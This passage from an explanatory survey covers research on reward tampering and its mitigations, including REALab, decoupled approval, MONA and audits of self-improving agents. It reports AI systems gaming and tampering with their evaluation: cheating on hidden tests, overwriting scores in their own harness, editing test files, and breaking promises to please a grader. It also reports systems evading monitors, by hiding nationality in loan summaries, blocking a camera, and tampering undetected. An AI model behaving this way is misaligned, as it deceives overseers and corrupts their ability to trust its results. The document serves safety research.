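Leike and colleagues make a similar one-sided claim for AI Safety Gridworlds, describing them as possible "minimal safety checks" for algorithms. Gridworlds are quicker to run, but their designers usually add a special rule for each kind of misbehaviour, such as the rule that a bucket makes tomatoes look watered. REALab doesn't need a special rule for tampering because an agent can tamper through the same physics that lets it push a block.

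The platform most like REALab is *Botworld*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built to study agents that can modify themselves and are part of their environment. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. It inspired REALab's registers but embeds agents more fully, because everything in Botworld is a register, including the agents. Kumar and colleagues gave up some of this embeddedness so that they could train neural networks. They built REALab on one of DeepMind's internal simulators and hoped other researchers would adapt the idea to their own platforms.

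### What makes tampering likely?

Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that make tampering more likely. A more capable agent more easily finds ways to tamper and is better at recognising when doing so would benefit it. Tampering is also more likely when each of the agent's actions can achieve more. An agent that can only move a joystick may need a long and improbable sequence of moves to tamper, while one that instructs a skilled lower-level controller may need only a single instruction. The risk also rises when the feedback mechanism is closely connected to the task. For example, an agent that talks to its supervisor all day can hardly avoid influencing them, while one that stacks boxes has little opportunity to do so.

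REALab reproduces the third condition poorly, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Language models that write and run code fit all three conditions much better. They can rewrite a file with one command, and the tests that score their work may be in the same project.

Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) cites it among studies of AI agents that changed reward code, tests or protected files.

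Much of the more recent evidence concerns gaming, or a mixture of gaming and tampering. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In its examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. This is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the scoring program still works as its designers wrote it.

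The cheating had a large effect on METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it left out the cheating attempts. METR considers none of these figures robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

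This evidence only weakly supports the idea that capability causes the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate, but METR did not believe it was significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research ability.

The tomato task, one of the gridworlds, is closer to RF-input tampering. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered, which suggests that it was exploiting the bucket. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both. The models had no training on the task, but they also weren't told its purpose, so it is hard to say whether GPT-5-mini was disregarding the designers' wishes or didn't know them.

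### Agents that rewrite their own software

Self-improving agents change their own code, which REALab rules out. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools and records its results. The agent repeatedly edits the harness, tests the new version, and keeps the versions that score well. If the harness includes the scoring code, the agent's task and its feedback mechanism are almost completely entangled, because the code it edits also determines its score.

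Wang and colleagues define "harness tampering" as any edit that compromises how the system runs, evaluates, selects or records its versions, or passes them on to later rounds. In their simplest example, two changed lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score and then save that score. Their definition deliberately ignores intent, so it avoids the question Kumar and colleagues couldn't answer.

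They first tested AI auditors by inserting pairs of tampering and harmless edits into real code changes. The auditor they chose, GPT-5.6 Luna, located 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then ran it on published records from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness.

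| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent | Where findings were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable | Running the agent (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 | Running the agent (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. Selection would likely keep them if they helped a version score well.

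These percentages include more than reward tampering. Wang and colleagues count overwritten scores, which clearly qualify, but also missing components and records with the wrong source, which may have no effect on the reward. The auditor's 6.3% false-positive rate also applies to each harmless edit, and one round can contain many. If each clean round had ten edits as confusing as the test cases, and the errors were independent, the auditor would wrongly flag nearly half of those rounds. Most real edits are probably less confusing, since Wang and colleagues designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering, and they also checked a sample of the real findings by hand. The large differences between systems suggest that the opportunity to tamper matters, although the systems differ in many other ways.

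### Does training make models seek reward?

None of this evidence shows whether the models care about reward. A language model trained with rewards might learn to do good work, to get high scores from the grader, the program that scores its work, or some mixture of the two. These possibilities look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished reward-seeking from following developers by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second should be more honest if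 it seeks reward.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

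A simpler explanation would be that later versions absorb invented documents better. To test this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of coding style and conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was weaker or uncertain on some types of task, and all the evidence comes from a single training run.

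Breaking the promise is not tampering, because the model leaves the grader alone and produces what the grader seems to reward. But a model that seeks a good verdict from the grader has a reason to tamper when it can. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to take control of the reward process, though they did not test this.

Højmark and colleagues examined two models that had already learned to tamper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained these models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to change the test files. Højmark and colleagues call this reward hacking, but under the 2021 definitions it is RF tampering, because the tests are the implemented reward function. On short programming tasks, reversing the beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted the behaviour of the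 original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. In the version that had learned to tamper, the shift was 86 points. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, which agrees with Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to please the grader as well as learning to change the tests.

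## Does decoupled approval stop agents from tampering?

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper if tampering raises the agent's score by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues proved this in 2020, and their best decoupled agent in REALab tampered no more often than an agent with a secure reward. However, the method needs a supervisor who can judge actions accurately. Later research has mostly used approval without decoupling.

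### Approval and short-sighted training

An approval score rates an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. For example, a chess teacher might approve of giving up a queen because it leads to checkmate four moves later. An agent that learns from such scores therefore doesn't need to add up future rewards. It can choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step, which is called myopic optimization. In practice, designers take an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, use approval as the reward, and set the weight on future rewards to zero.

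The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes the action that it estimates a person would rate highest after thinking at length. Christiano argued that this should fail more gently than giving an agent a goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users, while an approval-directed agent with a careless supervisor would probably just do careless work. However, the agent passes over good actions if the supervisor can't see why they are good.

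Myopic optimization removes part of the incentive to tamper, because the agent has no reason to spend ten steps walking to a register to move it on the eleventh. But the agent still gains if a single action both tampers and raises the score for that same action. For example, if the personal assistant opens an addictive game and the user then rates that choice, the game has already begun to affect the rating.

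The supervisor could avoid this by scoring each action before the agent takes it, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to get a similar benefit without the wait.

### The policy-gradient version

The simplest version of decoupled approval adapts policy gradients, a standard family of algorithms that directly adjust the probability of each action. The policy π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in state s, and it depends on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Each step of training goes as follows:

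1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k from the same policy, independently of each other.
3. It takes action a and asks the supervisor about k.
4. The world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives the score for k, which s′ may have corrupted.
5. Training adds α × (observed score) × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ, where α is a small step size. The higher the score, the more this raises the probability of k.

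Ordinary approval training is the same except that k is always the action the agent took.

The proof assumes that each state s′ adds a fixed amount c to the score, whatever the query. If δ(s, k) is the true approval, the expected update, leaving out α, is

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The last factor is always zero because probabilities sum to 1, so any change that makes some queries more likely must make others less likely. The corruption therefore cancels, and the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted approval, although single updates are noisier.

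Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a two-action task. The true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the tampering action, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. Under ordinary approval training, the agent receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Suppose a decoupled agent takes the tampering action with probability p. Queries about the good action then score 1 + 10p on average, and queries about tampering score 10p, so the good action leads by 1 however often the agent tampers. In 95 of 100 runs from random starting points, the decoupled agent favoured the good action more than 80% of the time, while an agent trained with ordinary approval never did. Uesato and colleagues attribute the decoupled agent's five failures to starting points that favoured tampering so strongly that the agent hardly explored.

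The result changes if the 10 points go only to queries about the tampering action. The good action then scores 1 and tampering scores 10p, so tampering scores higher when p exceeds 0.1. If an agent starts at p = 0.5, tampering scores 5 and the agent learns to tamper. If it starts at p = 0.05, tampering scores only 0.5 and training makes it rarer.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suggest a weaker guarantee might hold if the agent rarely chooses these actions.

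The personal assistant seems to be one of the hard cases, because a user absorbed in a game probably rates only games more highly. If the new taste lasts, queries about games would get the extra points even when the agent is doing something else. The comparison would then be 10 against 1 for any value of p, and decoupling wouldn't help.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query and the action independently is not enough here, because both draws follow the same changing policy. When tampering has the highest estimate, the agent is likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so those queries tend to coincide with the extra 10 points.

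Suppose the agent chooses tampering 90% of the time in one half of training and 10% in the other, and its queries follow the same probabilities. It tampers on 82% of the steps where it asks about tampering, but on only 18% of the steps where it asks about the good action. Tampering therefore gets an average score of 8.2 and the good action gets 2.8, although the good action scores 1 point higher within each half.

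An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing each update by the probability of the query. Both halves of training then count equally for both queries, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for the good action. The policy-gradient version doesn't need a separate correction because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, which already divides by the query's probability.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the estimated values converge to the differences in true approval. In the two-action task, the corrected algorithm favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15% of runs, depending on the starting estimates, and ordinary approval Q-learning never did.

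### Experiments in REALab

Uesato and colleagues' main experiment uses a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. They used the 10-point cut-off described earlier to count tampering.

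Uesato and colleagues used a neural network as the supervisor. They had trained it on a version of the task with secure rewards, and it scored each queried action by how much better it was than the average action. The network did nothing to discourage tampering. The results are averages over two training runs, each tested on 5,000 episodes.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
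|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure reward gained nothing from moving registers, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that figure. Decoupled Q-learning did somewhat worse, possibly because the correction works less well with neural networks, though Uesato and colleagues say there could be other explanations.

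Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from switching to myopic approval. With Q-learning, that switch cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling then cut it to 12%. The ordinary approval agents tampered when they came across a register on the way to the apples, then went back to collecting them. Decoupling should therefore matter most when the task brings the agent close to its feedback, as it does for a personal assistant.

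The approval agents also had better feedback, since their supervisor had already learned to solve the task. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from good approval without learning to tamper, but it doesn't show that people could provide such approval. Each method was run only twice, although tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning. The 0.3-point difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is too small to mean much.

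Uesato and colleagues also penalized a standard agent whenever a neural network detected tampering, but the agent eventually learned to tamper without being detected.

In a broader test, the researchers generated 1,000 small random tasks, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruptions larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the supervisor's true return. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in every task, and the ordinary approval agent succeeded in 35% of them.

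A second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, provides much less evidence about decoupling. The agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68% of episodes, while both policy-gradient agents tampered in 1%. But the researchers had trained the supervisor to avoid tampering, using a penalty based on the true reward. When they used a supervisor without this training, it tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgement from the agent's actions, but it can't correct a supervisor who approves of the wrong actions.

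### Could people supply the approval?

The proofs assume that the supervisor understands the world well enough to give accurate approval. Decoupling makes this harder, because the supervisor has to judge actions the agent didn't take and imagine what would have followed. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking the supervisor about larger actions, such as where a robot should go, instead of individual motor commands. But a single large action may set off a sequence of tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

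Collecting human feedback also takes a lot of time. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. Agents trained with earlier approval methods learned Atari Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so decoupled approval could probably work with far fewer steps, although those earlier methods were not decoupled.

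The theory also leaves open how agents generalize. The Q-learning proof covers agents that store a separate value for each action in each state. A neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others. Uesato and colleagues don't rule out that it could develop a tendency to tamper this way, even if checks prevented tampering during training.

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving a personal view, reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah liked that the method requires so little of the supervisor. If an assistant keeps its satisfaction ratings in a file and asks about rewriting the file, the supervisor only has to notice that rewriting it doesn't help the user, and doesn't have to recognize it as tampering or penalize it.

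Shah's main objection was that REALab resets everything after each episode. In many real settings, nobody can undo the tampering, so the agent would go on learning from corrupted feedback. This may be acceptable if each act of tampering does little harm, because training doesn't reinforce it. But if even one act would do unacceptable damage, such as rewriting the reward function's source code, failing to reinforce it afterward doesn't help.

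Shah added that this problem is worst for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that reasons about its actions in advance might never tamper if it had no incentive to. Language models do some of this reasoning, so the objection may apply less to them, although they also explore during training.

### Process-based feedback

Two of the researchers behind decoupled approval, Uesato and Kumar, later worked on a related idea for language models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training a model on grade-school mathematics with outcome-based feedback, which checks only the final answer, and with process-based feedback, which supervises each step of the reasoning.

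Without a learned model to score the answers, the two methods had similar rates of wrong final answers, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions. But among the problems with correct answers, the outcome-trained model made a reasoning mistake 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the other. In one solution, it correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The reasoning error rates are rough, because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

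The paper argues that process-based feedback also avoids incentives to tamper. If a user rates individual actions, an action that changes the user's preferences isn't credited with the higher ratings that follow. The researchers describe decoupling as "a particularly pure version" of process-based feedback, because it prevents the score from depending directly on the outcome. They didn't test this argument, and mathematics problems would be a poor test of it, since the model can't influence whoever marks its answers.

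### What MONA keeps and drops

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") develops the same idea for agents that might find strategies people don't understand. In a discussion of the work, Shah, one of its researchers, traced the idea to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. MONA keeps the far-sighted approval and the short-sighted training but drops the independent query, so the agent gets feedback on the action it actually takes.

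MONA restricts what the approval can depend on instead of decoupling it. In their introduction to the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the supervisor may use forecasts, research or the agent's own explanation, but must not check what happens after the action. This restriction also distinguishes MONA from much process-based training, which may score each step but still credits early steps with later rewards.

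The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Ordinary training produced tests that were trivial to pass and code that did badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, the model earned less observed reward but did better on the hidden tests.
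- In a loan task, the model summarized an application and then made a decision using only the summary. Nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
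- In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Agents with a long planning horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

Ordinary training and MONA received the same rewards in the two language-model tasks, but only ordinary training credited the first step with the reward from the second. This is fairly direct evidence that short-sighted training prevents the agent from setting up a later reward, at least in tasks the researchers built to make such strategies easy to find.

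The restriction on approval also mattered. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by how well a frozen copy of the model then made the decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because that helped the frozen copy score well.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, some models wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the supervisor about its current action. Decoupled approval addresses part of this gap, because an action that corrupts the feedback on its way to the agent isn't reinforced for doing so. In Unlock Door, the ordinary approval agents, which were the most like MONA, still tampered when a register was within reach.

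The gap could widen in practice. For agents that operate a computer, Shah recommended letting the supervisor see the immediate result of each action, to avoid silly mistakes. That seems sensible, but the action could then influence its own score.

A common way of training chatbots already resembles MONA. *MONA three month later* points out that people usually rate single responses, and training raises those ratings without considering the rest of the conversation. MONA can also allow planning towards rewards from the environment over a limited number of steps.

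The MONA researchers didn't recommend the method for early 2025 systems, because it may give up good strategies that people wouldn't anticipate, and Shah saw little serious reward hacking at the time. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that reward hacking has since become more of a practical concern, although it is unclear how much of that model's cheating required several steps.

### Learned supervisors and imagined ones

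MONA's best gridworld results used approval calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned supervisor. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the score.

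The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, and longer training could produce either a competent agent or one that hacks.

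Steven Byrnes's *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) returns to Christiano's original proposal and, following an earlier argument by Abram Demski, compares it with current-RF optimization. Current-RF optimization removes the agent's reason to rewrite its reward function. Similarly, an agent that judges plans by its supervisor's current opinion has no reason to brainwash the supervisor.

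Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. An agent may consider millions of plans, so it needs a learned imitation of the supervisor, which may be wrong. It may also consider plans the supervisor doesn't understand, such as an unfamiliar technique in nanotechnology, and the imitation would be no better at judging them.

Byrnes suggests that human pride shows the arrangement is possible. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into believing they are honest too, even if the trick would work, because they imagine the friend disapproving of the plan. But people do sometimes deceive those they admire, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that works this way.
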